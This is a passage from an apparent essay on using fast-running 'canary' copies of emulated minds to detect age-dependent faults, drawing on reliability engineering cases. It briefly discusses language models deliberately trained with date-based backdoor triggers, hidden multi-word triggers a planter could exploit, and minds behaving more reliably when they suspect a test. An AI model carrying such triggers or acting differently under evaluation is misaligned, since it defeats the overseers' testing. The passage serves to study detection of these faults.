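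Researchers have also deliberately trained language models to behave normally when the prompt indicates one year and differently when it indicates a later one. Such a model has no clock, so testers who suspect a date trigger can easily check for it by writing a later year into the prompt. This test might fail if the trigger depended on events mentioned in the text instead of the stated year.

Testers also have to choose the right dates. Digital's list for year-2000 testing included 9 September 1999, because a program might misread 9/9/99, and 29 February 2000, because some programs might miss the leap day. It also advised against tests beyond 19 January 2038, when another common time format, which counts seconds from the start of 1970, reaches its maximum. The same maximum would explain the Boeing 787's limit. An engineer who knew how a program stored time could calculate this date decades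 ahead, but nobody could read such a date from an emulated brain.

### Triggers that nobody thinks to test

Suppose a copied mind fails only when the caller is a child, the copy has just changed employer, and a fire alarm is ringing. If each circumstance occurs independently in one conversation in 1,000, all three coincide once in a billion conversations. A population of copies that holds a billion conversations a day would meet the combination about once a day. Testers who introduced one circumstance at a time would never see the failure.

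Combinations are sometimes easy to find. If the testers had listed a hundred possible circumstances, including these three, they could switch each one on or off at random in every test. About one test in eight would then contain all three, and 23 tests would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. If they left the fire alarm off their list, they would have to wait for one to ring by chance and would need about 12,000 tests for the same chance of a failure. If they left off two of the three, they would need about six million.

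In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, violations became common only when two conditions coincided, but those researchers knew which two to combine.

Searching works best when a partly correct guess produces a visible change. Suppose a trigger is made of four words in a fixed order, each from a list of 10,000. If every correct word made the mind slightly more agitated, testers could find the words one at a time in at most 40,000 attempts. If nothing happened until all four were right, they might have to try all 10¹⁶ combinations, which would take about 27,000 years at a billion attempts a day. The straight-line forecast would also fail in that case, because it needs near misses. Nobody is likely to say such a phrase by accident, but a person who had planted the fault could use it at any time.

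Jones and colleagues describe two ways an automated search for failures can mislead. It can find failures too rare to ever come up in use, and it can miss common ones by varying the wrong feature of the input or by stopping at a poor solution. For example, a search that changes only the wording of a conversation would never reveal that the copy's change of employer matters.

Engineers can partly protect themselves against triggers nobody has imagined by inspecting the program. ADTmag recommends measuring the share of altered lines of code that the tests have run, and writing more tests to reach the rest. A line that no test has run might contain a fault that only an unusual input would trigger. Digital told its customers that testing could not replace examining the code. But a program can still fail on an untried combination of inputs after tests have run every line, and an emulated brain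 has no equivalent list of lines. Examiners might record which groups of neurons never became active in any canary, but they would not know what events would activate those neurons.

### Triggers that need an aged mind

Some faults may require both a long running time and a trigger. The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed because its clock had been running for days when a Scud arrived. A hundred-hour test without an incoming missile would not have revealed the failure.

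Long experience might change how a mind responds to a rare event. A copy that has checked the same alarm for thirty years without finding an emergency might dismiss the first real one, while a young copy would respond properly. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) tests a related idea in language models that call the same tool repeatedly. The original hypothesis was that a model would comment more on each failure as failures became rarer, until they were so rare that it stopped treating them as important. Whether this pattern was visible depended on how the researchers asked the model to respond, so the paper is at most a lead for research on old minds.

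A simple calculation shows why such faults are hard to find. Suppose each copy meets a certain event once in 1,000 subjective years on average, and the event causes a breakdown only in copies older than *g* = 40. If *n* copies each live for *T* years, with *T* greater than *g*, and *r* is the yearly rate of the event, the chance of seeing a breakdown is

1 − exp(−*nr*(*T* − *g*)).

If *T* is less than *g*, the chance is zero. A thousand young canaries that each live for three years would meet the event about three times in total, without harm. The examiners might then conclude that the event is harmless. One canary that lived to fifty would spend ten years in the vulnerable state and have only a 1 per cent chance of breaking down. Among a billion copies over forty, about a million would break down every year.

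To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one breakdown, the operator needs about 3,000 subjective years of life past the age of forty, summed across all canaries. Running 300 canaries to the age of fifty would provide this, but 12,000 of their 15,000 subjective years would be spent reaching forty. The operator could avoid most of those 12,000 years by ageing one canary to forty and branching the others from it.

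## How much warning a faster canary can give

A fast canary copy is useful only if it reaches the dangerous age well before the population does. Suppose every copy of a template fails after *L* years of subjective time. A canary at speed factor *s* fails after *L*/*s* calendar years, and a population at speed factor *v* fails after *L*/*v*. If they start on the same day, the warning time is the difference:

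*W* = *L*(1/*v* − 1/*s*).

If a fault appears after thirty years, a canary at speed factor 100 fails after 0.3 years, or about 110 days. A population at human speed would fail after thirty years, so the operator has about 29.7 years of warning. A population at speed factor 50 would fail after 0.6 years, which leaves 0.3 years of warning. A population at speed factor 100 would fail on the same day as the canary, which leaves no warning.

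This ideal case assumes that a faster copy fails at the same subjective age as a slower one, that all copies fail at exactly that age, and that examiners recognise the failure at once. Any time they spend finding the cause and a remedy reduces the warning time left.

The warning cannot exceed *L*/*v*, the time the population takes to reach the fault, however fast the canary runs. A canary running twice as fast as the population gives half of that maximum, one ten times as fast gives 90 per cent, and one a hundred times as fast gives 99 per cent.

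The US Army has used a modest version of this method on helicopters. *Lead-the-Fleet* (Gorak and Kwinn, 2004) describes a programme that flies a few aircraft harder and more often than the rest to find faults first. One target was to fly them at least twice as much as normal. At twice the normal rate, a part that fails after a fixed number of flight hours would fail in half the calendar time. An earlier version of the programme, from 1986 to 1995, led to 35 changes to equipment and maintenance and saved about $100 million. But Gorak and Kwinn found that the later programme's data did not correlate with data from the rest of the fleet, which makes it hard to predict the fleet's failure rate from the test aircraft.

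Nuclear power stations use a larger speedup. Operators place capsules of test material closer to the reactor core than the pressure vessel wall, so the capsules absorb neutrons faster. In an example from ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Monitoring the Neutron Exposure of LWR Reactor Pressure Vessels* (2025), a capsule receives in twelve years the exposure that the vessel's most exposed point receives in sixty. By the formula, that gives 48 years of warning. However, engineering practice suggests removing capsules before they exceed twice the vessel's lifetime exposure, a limit they would reach here after 24 years. Without other measures, the reactor would run for its last 36 years with no instruments recording its neutron exposure. A canary copy that lives its whole life in a few months would also miss anything that changed later, so the operator would need to start new canaries at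 intervals.

### The first failures in a large population

Copies with a real fault would probably fail at different ages, and a billion copies have many more chances of an early failure than a few canaries do. In the earlier Weibull example, with *c* = 30 and *k* = 5, ten independent canaries at speed factor 100 have an even chance of at least one failure within 64 days, at a subjective age of about 17.6 years or younger. A population of a billion at human speed has an even chance of at least one failure within about 160 days. The operator would get about three months' warning of the first failure in the population, but almost twelve years' warning before 1 per cent of it had failed.

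If the population runs at speed factor 50, its first failure will probably come within the first few days, about two months before any canary fails. That failure would be the earliest warning, provided that someone noticed it among a billion copies and recognised what it meant. The population would lose 1 per cent of its members by day 87, about three weeks after the first canary failure.

### When the population is already fast

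The formula is least favourable in the society that Hanson forecasts. *Variations*, a chapter of his book, puts most ems within a factor of four of a thousand times human speed. The first ems would run near human speed. Typical speeds might later fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

Early emulations would therefore be the easiest to protect. If they ran at human speed and the hardware for a canary at speed factor 10 already existed, the canary would give 27 years of warning of a fault that appears after thirty subjective years. A population running at speed factor 1,000 would reach the same fault in eleven days, so a canary started on the same day could give no more than eleven days of warning. Hanson expects speeds to cluster at standard levels, each about eight times the last. A canary one level up, at 8,000, would give 9.6 days. A canary at a million would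 fail after 16 minutes and give almost the full eleven days.

Eleven days is very little for human officials. For investigators who also run at speed factor 1,000, it is thirty years of working time.

In *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson makes rough guesses about the upper limit on speed. Beyond about a million times human speed, he expects each extra 1 per cent of speed to cost more than 1 per cent extra, with the premium growing without limit as speed approaches a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. Most ems would run well below the limit, partly because they need to talk to one another. Hanson estimates that ems running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to avoid noticeable delays. By the same reasoning, a canary running at a million times human speed would need its companions within 15 metres, and they would have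 to run as fast as it does.

Some working copies may already run at the highest speed available. Hanson expects managers and programmers to be fast, and imagines firms led by a single very fast boss. No canary can outrun such a copy, so the operator can protect it only by giving the canary a head start. If the canary starts *H* calendar years before the population, the warning time becomes

*W* = *H* + *L*(1/*v* − 1/*s*).

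When the canary and the released copies run at the same speed, the warning time is *H*. At speed factor 100, a canary that starts one calendar year early stays a hundred subjective years ahead. An operator who wants to see what happens at thirty subjective years before releasing any copies must wait *L*/*s*, which is 110 days at speed factor 100 and eleven days at 1,000.

The operator can also slow the population down. Because the computing power a copy needs is roughly proportional to its speed, two copies at half speed can do about as much work as one at full speed with about the same computing power. They need about twice the memory, as Grace's comparison of Anna and Ben implies. If the population in the main example ran at speed factor 50 instead of 100, the warning time would rise from zero to 110 days. Slowing down would suit work that the operator can divide among more copies, such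 as answering calls, but not a single long project that one mind has to complete.

### What an accelerated lifetime costs

In this section, a machine is the hardware that runs one copy at human speed. As long as the hardware needed is proportional to speed, running a canary for thirty subjective years takes about thirty machine-years at any speed, but a faster canary needs more machines at once.

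| Speed factor | Calendar time for 30 subjective years | Machines needed at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 1 |
| 100 | 110 days | 100 |
| 1,000 | 11 days | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 minutes | 1,000,000 |

A long trial uses very little machine time compared with the population. A billion copies at human speed use about thirty machine-years every second. A more realistic trial, with ten canaries that each have four companions running at the same speed, would take 1,500 machine-years, which the population uses in about 47 seconds.

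The number of machines available at one time is a tighter limit. An operator with 10,000 machines could run ten canaries without companions at speed factor 1,000, or one at 10,000. Buying a million machines for a 16-minute trial would be wasteful unless the machines could run working copies afterwards. *Fast Em Bosses* suggests that brief speedups might be cheap on compatible hardware that can absorb the extra heat for a while. Longer ones might require moving the mind to different hardware, which could be expensive.

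Work outside the simulation also limits how quickly a trial can finish. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* compares emulated minds to people in a fictional room where a year passes during each day outside. The essay applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when only part of a task becomes faster, the remaining parts limit the overall speedup. Suppose examiners pause the canary after each subjective year and spend one calendar day assessing it. At speed factor 100, thirty years of life and thirty assessments take 140 days. At speed factor 10,000 they take 31 days, so running the canary a hundred times faster shortens the trial only by a factor of about 4.5. Faster examiners would reduce the delay, but they should not be copies of the same template, because they might share its fault.

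Speed does not reduce what the canary goes through. If it becomes ill at twenty and the operator runs it to thirty, it experiences ten years of illness, even if only 37 days pass on the calendar.

### When the template changes

A canary's record applies only to the template it started from. If the operator later trains that template further, alters the mind slightly or changes the emulation software, a new canary has to start from the revised version and live through the same years again.

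If the operator revises the template every *R* calendar years and replaces the canary each time, no canary lives longer than *sR* subjective years. With monthly revisions and a speed factor of 100, that is 8.3 years, which is too short to reach a fault that appears at thirty. Reaching it would take a speed factor of at least *L*/*R*, or 360. Copies of older versions may keep working for years after a revision, and each version still in use needs its own canary.

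Some rules for current AI models also require a new assessment after a change. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers developers of general-purpose AI in the European Union. If a deliberate change seriously weakens the case that a model's risks are acceptable, signatories must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. The code's examples of relevant changes include further training and access to new tools.

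Repeating thirty subjective years after every small change seems excessive. To use any of the old record, however, the operator has to assume that the revised template is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much this assumption is worth. Suppose the old system fails with a known probability *p*, and the assessor has confidence *C* that the new system is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its expected probability of failure could be as high as

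1 − *C*(1 − *p*).

Suppose 1 per cent of copies of the old template fail by the age of forty, and the operator is 95 per cent sure that the revision is no worse. In the worst case, where a revision that is worse always fails, the expected failure rate could be almost 6 per cent. About five of those percentage points come from doubt about the revision, which running more canaries from the old template would not reduce. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) makes a similar point about engineering in general, that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old data.

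Tests of the revised template reduce the doubt, but combining them with the old record can mislead. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is true even if the assessor is certain that the new system is better. If the assessor applies the range of failure rates thought possible for the old system to the new one and then adds the new test results, the conclusion is too optimistic.

For example, suppose the old template might have had a fault that causes a breakdown in half of all crises. A copy with that fault would get through ten crises only about once in a thousand trials, so ten calm responses would nearly rule it out. Then suppose the revision reduced the breakdown rate to one crisis in twenty. A revised copy that still had the fault would get through ten crises about 60 per cent of the time, so ten calm responses would be much weaker evidence that the fault was gone.

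The old record can still reduce the testing needed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has driven safely in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. If the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the winter record raises confidence that it meets the safety target from 84 to 90 per cent. Further winter driving raises that confidence by less and less.

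In that example the surroundings change and the car stays the same. A revised mind is probably a harder case, because the revision might affect how the mind ages. To carry over a thirty-year record, the operator has to assume that the revised template is no worse than the old one at any age up to thirty. A revision that made young copies calmer but caused them to stop learning at 25 would look like an improvement in any short test.

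### Branching from saved states

To learn more from one long life, an operator can run a canary to the age of thirty, save its state at ten, twenty and thirty, and start many new copies, or branches, from each saved state. The branches have different jobs, companions and random numbers. Examiners also give some of them probes, such as a chance to steal, a sudden bereavement or an unfamiliar skill to learn.

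Suppose the operator starts a hundred branches at each of the three ages and runs every branch for one subjective year. The original canary takes 30 machine-years and the branches take 300, for a total of 330. Raising 300 separate canaries from the template to the same ages would take 6,300 machine-years. At speed factor 100, the branches would finish in less than four days if the operator had enough hardware to run them all at once.

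Branches also allow cleaner comparisons between ages. If examiners give one canary the same test at ten, twenty and thirty, it may remember the earlier tests, and a harsh test at ten could alter the rest of its life. If they instead test a separate copy branched at each age, each copy takes the test for the first time and the original canary never takes it.

Saved states can also help to find the cause of a failure. Suppose the canary breaks down at 35. The operator goes back to the state saved at 20 and starts fifty branches with different lives. If nearly all break down at about 35, the cause was probably already present at 20. If only a few do, something that happened later probably mattered. Repeating this from other saved states narrows the search. With one of Hanson's snapshots every five subjective minutes, there would be about 3.7 million saved states in 35 years, and halving the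 range 22 times would narrow it to one. The method works only if the fault persists once it has appeared and each round has enough branches to distinguish a cause from chance.

After some revisions, branching can shorten a new trial. If the operator changes only the emulation software, they could load the states saved at ages ten, twenty and thirty into the new version and run them in parallel for ten years each. At speed factor 100, this would cover ages ten to forty in 37 days, while a new canary would take 146 days to reach forty. But no branch would have spent more than ten years on the new software, so the trial would miss any fault that takes longer than that to build up.

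The main weakness of branches is that they share a past. Suppose one life in ten develops a hidden fault by the age of twenty, depending on what happens during that life. A single canary has a 10 per cent chance of carrying the fault, and however many branches start from that canary at twenty, either all of them will carry the fault or none will. If ten canaries live independently to thirty and the operator divides the same 300 branches among them, the chance that at least one canary carries the fault by twenty is 65 per cent. The total machine time rises from 330 to 600 machine-years.

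*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when tests may not be independent, a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with some. One possible reason is that a perfect record may mean the tests all repeated the same result. That would be a natural worry with 300 branches of one mind.

Probes are also better at showing which faults exist than how often they will cause failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults found each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing a hundred of those would prevent one failure every fifty years, while repairing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten times as many. If half the branches break down after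 a staged bereavement, the operator still needs to know how often working copies will be bereaved in order to estimate how often they will fail.

A branch may also guess that it is in a test. Hanson expects ems to agree to occasional simulations that they cannot tell from reality. They would then suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happened, and behave especially loyally and reliably. An unusual probe would therefore show less about how the mind behaves when it does not suspect a test.

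Finally, the operator has to decide what happens to the branches afterwards. Hanson thinks ems would accept making copies that end after a short task, often within a working day, and would regard the lost time as something they chose not to remember. A branch that has lived for a year, made friends and learned a new job might not see its ending that way. Storing its final state would cost little and would make it possible to restart the branch later.

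## When a faster copy fails in the same way as a slower one

The warning times in the last section all assume that a canary copy at speed factor 100 breaks down at the same subjective age as a copy at human speed. Engineers make a similar assumption when they test a product by working it harder than its owners will. They often have little choice. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of communications satellites, whose makers may have only eight months to test parts that must then work for 10 or 15 years. *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (Meeker and Escobar, 1998), an earlier paper by the same two statisticians, warns that it is dangerous to use such tests to predict how a product will perform in ordinary use.

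### A washing machine, a toaster and a copier

The acceleration factor is a product's life in ordinary use divided by its life in the test, both in calendar time. If a product lasts ten years in use and one year in the test, the factor is 10.

The simplest way to accelerate a test is to use the product more often. In an example from Escobar and Meeker, half the bearings in a certain washing machine fail within 12 years at 8 loads a week, or about 5,000 loads. A tester who runs 16 loads a day, or 112 a week, reaches 5,000 loads in about ten months. The acceleration factor is 112/8 = 14. The tester could learn something useful within weeks, because not every bearing has to fail.

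This calculation is correct only if the bearings fail after the same number of loads at both rates, a condition engineers call reciprocity. The condition applies to the whole spread of lifetimes as well as the average. When reciprocity holds, the acceleration factor equals the ratio of the two rates of use. For a copied mind, it would equal the ratio of the two speed factors.

Reciprocity can fail in either direction. A toaster needs to cool between slices. Running it without a pause lets heat build up, so it may fail after fewer slices than it would in a kitchen, making the test too pessimistic. Certain copier parts tend to last for more pages when the machine prints faster, so a fast test can overestimate how many pages they would last in an office. Escobar and Meeker do not explain why this happens to the copier parts, but they note that some products also deteriorate while idle. Meeker,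 Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list ignoring idle time among the common mistakes in this kind of test.

An operator could make the toaster mistake with a mind by giving a canary copy four hundred conversations in each subjective day instead of forty. The canary would reach ten thousand conversations sooner, but it would lose its rest and might break down from exhaustion. Raising the speed factor avoids this because it speeds up the whole simulated day, including sleep, as if the tester could speed up the toaster's cooling along with its heating.

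### When reciprocity nearly holds

If the rate of use affects how much use a product can take, engineers often replace the simple ratio with a power of it. For a canary at speed factor *s*, compared with copies at human speed, the acceleration factor becomes

*A* = *s*^*p*.

Reciprocity corresponds to *p* = 1. Suppose copies running at human speed fail at *L* subjective years. The canary fails after *L*/*s*^*p* calendar years, by which time it has lived *L* × *s*^(1−*p*) subjective years. The table gives its subjective age at failure when *L* is thirty, for illustrative values of *p*.

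| Speed factor | Age at failure if *p* = 0.9 | Age at failure if *p* = 1 | Age at failure if *p* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 30 | 24 |
| 100 | 48 | 30 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 15 |

If *p* is 0.9, a canary at speed factor 100 fails after about 173 calendar days instead of 110. An operator whose population runs at human speed would still have more than 29 years of warning, only two months less than before. The greater danger is that the operator stops the canary at a subjective age of forty, finds it healthy, and declares the template safe to that age, when every copy at human speed will fail at thirty.

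Engineers estimate *p* by testing at two or more speeds. If canaries failed at about 48 at speed factor 100 and at about 60 at speed factor 1,000, they could calculate that *p* is 0.9 and that copies at human speed should fail at 30. That prediction depends on the same rule holding down to human speed, where nobody has yet seen a failure.

### Predicting a lifetime and finding a weakness

Engineers use the term "accelerated test" for two procedures. The first, which Escobar and Meeker call quantitative, predicts how long a product will last in ordinary use. It requires engineers to know which failure they are looking for and how the test conditions speed it up. In the second, qualitative kind, engineers shake, heat and cool a product far beyond normal use to see what breaks, then decide whether the same failure could happen in ordinary use.

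Mixing up the two can be expensive. Escobar and Meeker cite a costly effort by engineers to remove a fault that appeared only under extreme stress and would never have occurred in use. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos say it is also a mistake to predict a lifetime from a qualitative test.

Running a canary through an ordinary life at high speed is a quantitative test, while putting a branch through a staged bereavement is closer to a qualitative one. If a canary breaks down at 35 after decades of twenty-hour working days, the operator has found a weakness but still does not know whether or when copies with normal hours will break down.

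Quantitative tests can also mislead. Meeker (2016), in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, describes a refrigerator compressor that General Electric developed in the 1980s. The company stopped its accelerated tests after a year without failures, and more than a million of the compressors were in service by 1987. The first one failed after a year and a half, and virtually all would eventually have failed early. Replacing them cost more than $450 million. In 1972, AT&T introduced a battery that was supposed to last 70 years, based on an accelerated test. Problems began in 1978, and AT&T had to replace a large proportion of the batteries.

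Part of the difficulty with physical products is that nobody knows the acceleration factor exactly. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a glued electronic part that normally works at 50°C. Testing it at 120°C makes the glue decay chemically 13 to 46 times faster, depending on a property of the reaction that engineers know only roughly. Six months without a failure could therefore represent anywhere from 6.5 to 23 years of normal use.

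Heat also speeds up some kinds of decay more than others, and too much heat causes failures that would never happen in use. Meeker notes that tests of whole systems usually allow less acceleration than tests of single parts. A mind is a very complicated whole system, so if the operator had to accelerate it with something like heat, they probably couldn't accelerate it much. But a faster computer can speed up every part of a simulation by the same known factor.

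### Why speed need not matter to a program

Consider a closed program, which receives nothing from outside except a fixed list of inputs. If it is also deterministic, its present state and its next input completely determine its next state:

*x*(*n* + 1) = *f*(*x*(*n*), *u*(*n*)).

Here *x*(*n*) is the state after *n* steps, *u*(*n*) is the input at that step and *f* is the program. Calendar time does not appear in the formula, so a computer that runs each step a thousand times faster passes through the same states in the same order. A program that fails at step one trillion on a slow machine also fails at that step on a fast one.

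Reciprocity is exact for such a program, which is more than engineers need for bearings. Two bearings from the same factory fail after different numbers of loads, and reciprocity only requires the spread of those numbers to be the same at both rates. Two runs of a deterministic program fail at the same step, like the thousand identical copies described earlier. Trivedi treats this as a drawback for engineers who want a backup, but it is an advantage for an operator who wants to use a faster copy to learn of a failure in advance.

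A brain emulation could in principle be a program of this kind, with any random numbers drawn from a stored list. Whether a real one would be depends on how it is built, and speed could affect the result in at least four ways. The following is an inference from how computers work, since there is no emulated mind to examine.

### What would make speed matter

A faster canary gives no early warning of a failure that depends on calendar time if it starts together with the other copies. Suppose the software that runs the copies contains a counter like the Boeing 787's, which overflows after 248 days. If a canary at speed factor 100 and a population at human speed start together, the counter stops them all on the same day, when the canary is 68 subjective years old and the other copies are eight months old.

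A fast canary can also miss a fault that depends on the machine's clock. Suppose the software disconnects a simulated ear whenever no signal arrives for a tenth of a second by that clock. At human speed, a pause of half a subjective second would disconnect the ear. At speed factor 100, the same pause lasts only a two-hundredth of a second by the clock, so the ear stays connected. The operator could avoid both problems by having all the software count simulation steps instead of seconds.

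The second is timing between processors. A fast emulation would divide the brain among many processors that constantly exchange messages, and the result may depend on which message arrives first. Even addition can depend on order. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Differences this small could grow until two copies with the same inputs behave noticeably differently.

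That would end exact reciprocity, but the engineers' version might still hold, with fast and slow copies failing at the same range of ages. The engineers' version could also break down if higher speed made late messages more common. Programmers can prevent this by making every processor wait for all the messages in a step and then handle them in a fixed order, though this slows the system somewhat. Timing faults like these are also hard to find in ordinary software, and Trivedi cites an accelerated test designed to provoke one type, data races.

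The third is hardware errors, which occasionally change a stored number and occur at a rate that depends on calendar time, not subjective time. Suppose that, on average, one harmful error per calendar year gets past the computer's checks and into a copy's memory. A copy at human speed would collect about thirty errors in thirty subjective years. A canary at speed factor 100 would live those years in 110 days and collect 0.3 errors on average, with a 74 per cent chance of collecting none. If damage from such errors eventually ruins a mind, the canary would look much healthier than a human-speed copy of the same subjective age.

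If the operator runs the canary a hundred times faster by using a hundred times as many processors, the canary uses about as many processor-hours per subjective year as a slow copy, and would have about as many processor errors. But it uses roughly the same amount of memory for a hundredth of the time, so it has fewer memory errors. The operator could make up the difference by inserting errors into the canary's memory at a hundred times the natural rate.

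The last is a shortcut taken to gain speed. If a program updates each simulated neuron once a millisecond instead of ten times, it needs about a tenth of the computation. But it is then a different program, and the small errors in each step might add up over decades. A canary that ran this way would resemble the template but would not be an exact copy. To avoid this, the operator has to run the same program for the canary and the population, including any shortcuts, and let only the hardware differ.

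The operator can check for all four directly by starting two copies from one saved state, giving them the same recorded inputs and random numbers, running them at different speeds for a subjective week, and comparing the final states digit by digit. Any difference means that speed, or something that comes with it, has affected the result. A perfect match covers only that week, and the software might read a clock only once a year. The operator could therefore keep a slow twin of the canary running for as long as the template is in use, and periodically compare its state with the one the canary saved at the same age.

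### Accelerated tests of ageing software

Researchers have sped up the slow failures of ordinary software and, in at least one case, checked the result. Matias, Trivedi and Maciel (2010), in *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure*, did this with the leaky web server described earlier. They sped up the leak by using larger pages rather than a faster computer.

Trivedi reports that the researchers ran seven tests at each of three page sizes, and the server lasted about 9,000 requests at the smallest size and 2,200 at the largest. They fitted a curve in which doubling the page size cuts the server's life to about a quarter, then extended it to the ordinary page size to predict an average life of 36,548 requests. With ordinary pages, the server actually lasted 34,357 requests on average, so the prediction was about 6 per cent too high. The observed average fell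 within the prediction's 90 per cent confidence interval. The 21 accelerated runs needed 105,600 requests, about a seventh of the 721,497 needed for 21 ordinary runs.

Matias, Barbetta and colleagues (2010), in *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments*, cut the testing time by a factor of close to 685, also with a web server. They measured how quickly the server deteriorated under various loads and calculated when it would fail instead of waiting for the failure. The factor of 685 describes the time saved, not the accuracy of the forecast.

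A third experiment shows how much a prediction can depend on the choice of curve. Zhao, Jin and colleagues, in *Injecting Memory Leaks to Accelerate Software Failures*, built a simulated online bookshop that normally lost about 0.012 kilobytes of memory a second. They added code that leaked between 56 and 166 kilobytes a second, at least 4,600 times as fast. All 28 test runs failed after 425 to 1,360 seconds. The researchers then fitted two standard curves to predict the bookshop's life at the normal rate. The curves matched the test results about equally well, but one gave an average life of 24.4 days and the other 10.2 days.

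Assuming exact reciprocity gives a third answer, about 63 days. That is how long the bookshop would take at the normal rate to lose about 66 megabytes, the amount it had lost on average when it failed at the slowest of the four test rates. But at the fastest test rate, it lost about 74 megabytes before it failed, so reciprocity was off by 12 per cent within the range of the tests. Extending that small trend to a rate 4,600 times slower reduces the estimate from 63 days to roughly 25.

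Nobody waited to see which figure was right. Zhao, Jin and colleagues later checked their accelerated results against a simulation in *Software rejuvenation scheduling* (2014), because a real-time check would have taken too long. A simulation can reveal mistakes in the calculations, but it cannot show how the real bookshop behaves when it leaks slowly.

Escobar and Meeker quote a warning about such distances from R. A. Evans, who wrote on accelerated testing in the 1970s and 1990s. Evans considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable, but thought that much larger ones tend to involve "lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". His warning fits the bookshop well, but it does not apply to a closed, deterministic mind at speed factor 1,000. That mind lives under exactly the conditions the operator wants to know about, so the operator does not need to extrapolate. The warning applies again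 as soon as a clock, a stray error or a heavier workload makes the fast copy's life differ from the slow copy's.

### Forecasting from a decline

Engineers can shorten a test further by measuring a decline and calculating when it will become a failure. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes in which a diode counted as failed when its light fell to 60 per cent of the original level. None failed during the test. The engineers ran diodes at six combinations of temperature and current. They plotted the loss of light against the square root of the running time, which made the curves nearly straight. They then extended each line to the 60 per cent level and took the time at that point as the failure time.

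The researchers had to leave out the diodes from the harshest condition, 130°C and 40 milliamps, where a new kind of failure had appeared. When they first included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of how long the diodes would last in ordinary use. In a related analysis, a more flexible formula fitted the test data better but predicted that diodes would fail sooner in normal conditions than in the test.

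An operator could use the same method on a canary. Suppose its speed at learning new skills has fallen by 5 per cent at ten subjective years, and the operator would count a fall of 20 per cent as a failure. If the loss grows in proportion to time, the canary will fail at forty years. If it grows with the square root of time, as with the diodes, the canary will fail at 160, and if it grows with the square of time, at twenty. A single measurement can't distinguish these curves, so the operator would have to test the canary at several ages. At five years, the loss would be 2.5 per cent on the first curve, 3.5 per cent on the second and 1.25 per cent on the third. Detecting such small differences would take many tests, which the operator could spread over branches from the same saved state.

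The extra warning would matter most for a fast population. If a fault causes failure at age thirty but a measurable decline by age ten, a canary at speed factor 100 would show the decline after 37 days and fail after 110. A population at speed factor 50 would then be five years old when the warning came, instead of fifteen. This works only for faults that cause a measurable decline. If a fault appears suddenly at a certain age, there may be no decline beforehand, and even a canary at speed factor 100 would have to reach that age to reveal it.

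### The Comet's strengthened fuselage

An accelerated test can reproduce ordinary use perfectly and still mislead if the object tested differs from those in service. The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952, was the first jet airliner with a pressurised cabin. A pressurised cabin stretches slightly when the aircraft climbs and shrinks back when it lands, and thousands of these cycles can crack the metal. Testers can pressurise and depressurise a fuselage on the ground much faster than an airline can fly it through the same cycles.

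According to the FAA's account of the Comet accidents, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, de Havilland first tested whether the cabin could withstand excessive pressure. It pressurized a prototype fuselage to between one and two times the normal working pressure about 30 times, and to slightly over working pressure another 2,000 times. The rules required only 1.33 times the working pressure. In the summer of 1953, after new rules on metal fatigue began to appear, the company used the same fuselage for a fatigue test. The fuselage lasted 16,000 cycles before it failed from cracks at the corner of a window. The company expected each aircraft to make 10,000 flights, so the result seemed reassuring.

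On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. On 8 April another crashed near Naples after 900 flights, killing 21. Investigators then put a Comet that had already made 1,230 flights into a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. The cabin failed at the corner of an escape hatch window after another 1,830 cycles.

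The difference came from the earlier pressure test. The squarish windows concentrated stress at their corners, and at twice the working pressure this stress permanently changed the metal there. This process, called cold-working, made the corners more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had undergone such a test. The prototype lasted at least twelve times as long as the aircraft that crashed, even though testers had used realistic cycles and counted them correctly. A 1956 British rule required fatigue tests to use a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

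The tank test was also an accelerated test, but it was much more accurate because it used an ordinary aircraft. Even so, that aircraft lasted 3,060 cycles in all, more than twice as many as the one lost near Elba. Testing a single ordinary aircraft did not show how early the weakest ones would fail.

A canary copy could mislead examiners in the same way as the strengthened fuselage. If a young canary learns to cope with a series of staged crises and then stays well for forty subjective years, the examiners have shown only that a mind with that training lasts forty years, and the copies in the population never had the training. This is another reason to keep staged crises to separate branches and to run the long trial on a fresh copy of the template. Repeating the trial with several fresh canaries would also help to show how much their ages at failure vary.

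### Fialuridine and the missing mechanism

The animals used to test the drug fialuridine lacked the mechanism that made people ill. In 1993, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began giving it to 15 patients with hepatitis B in a trial that should have lasted six months. For the first eight weeks, the drug had a strong effect on the virus and very few side effects (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014, *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*). By week 13, the doctors had stopped the trial. Seven patients developed liver failure. Five died, and two survived after emergency transplants.

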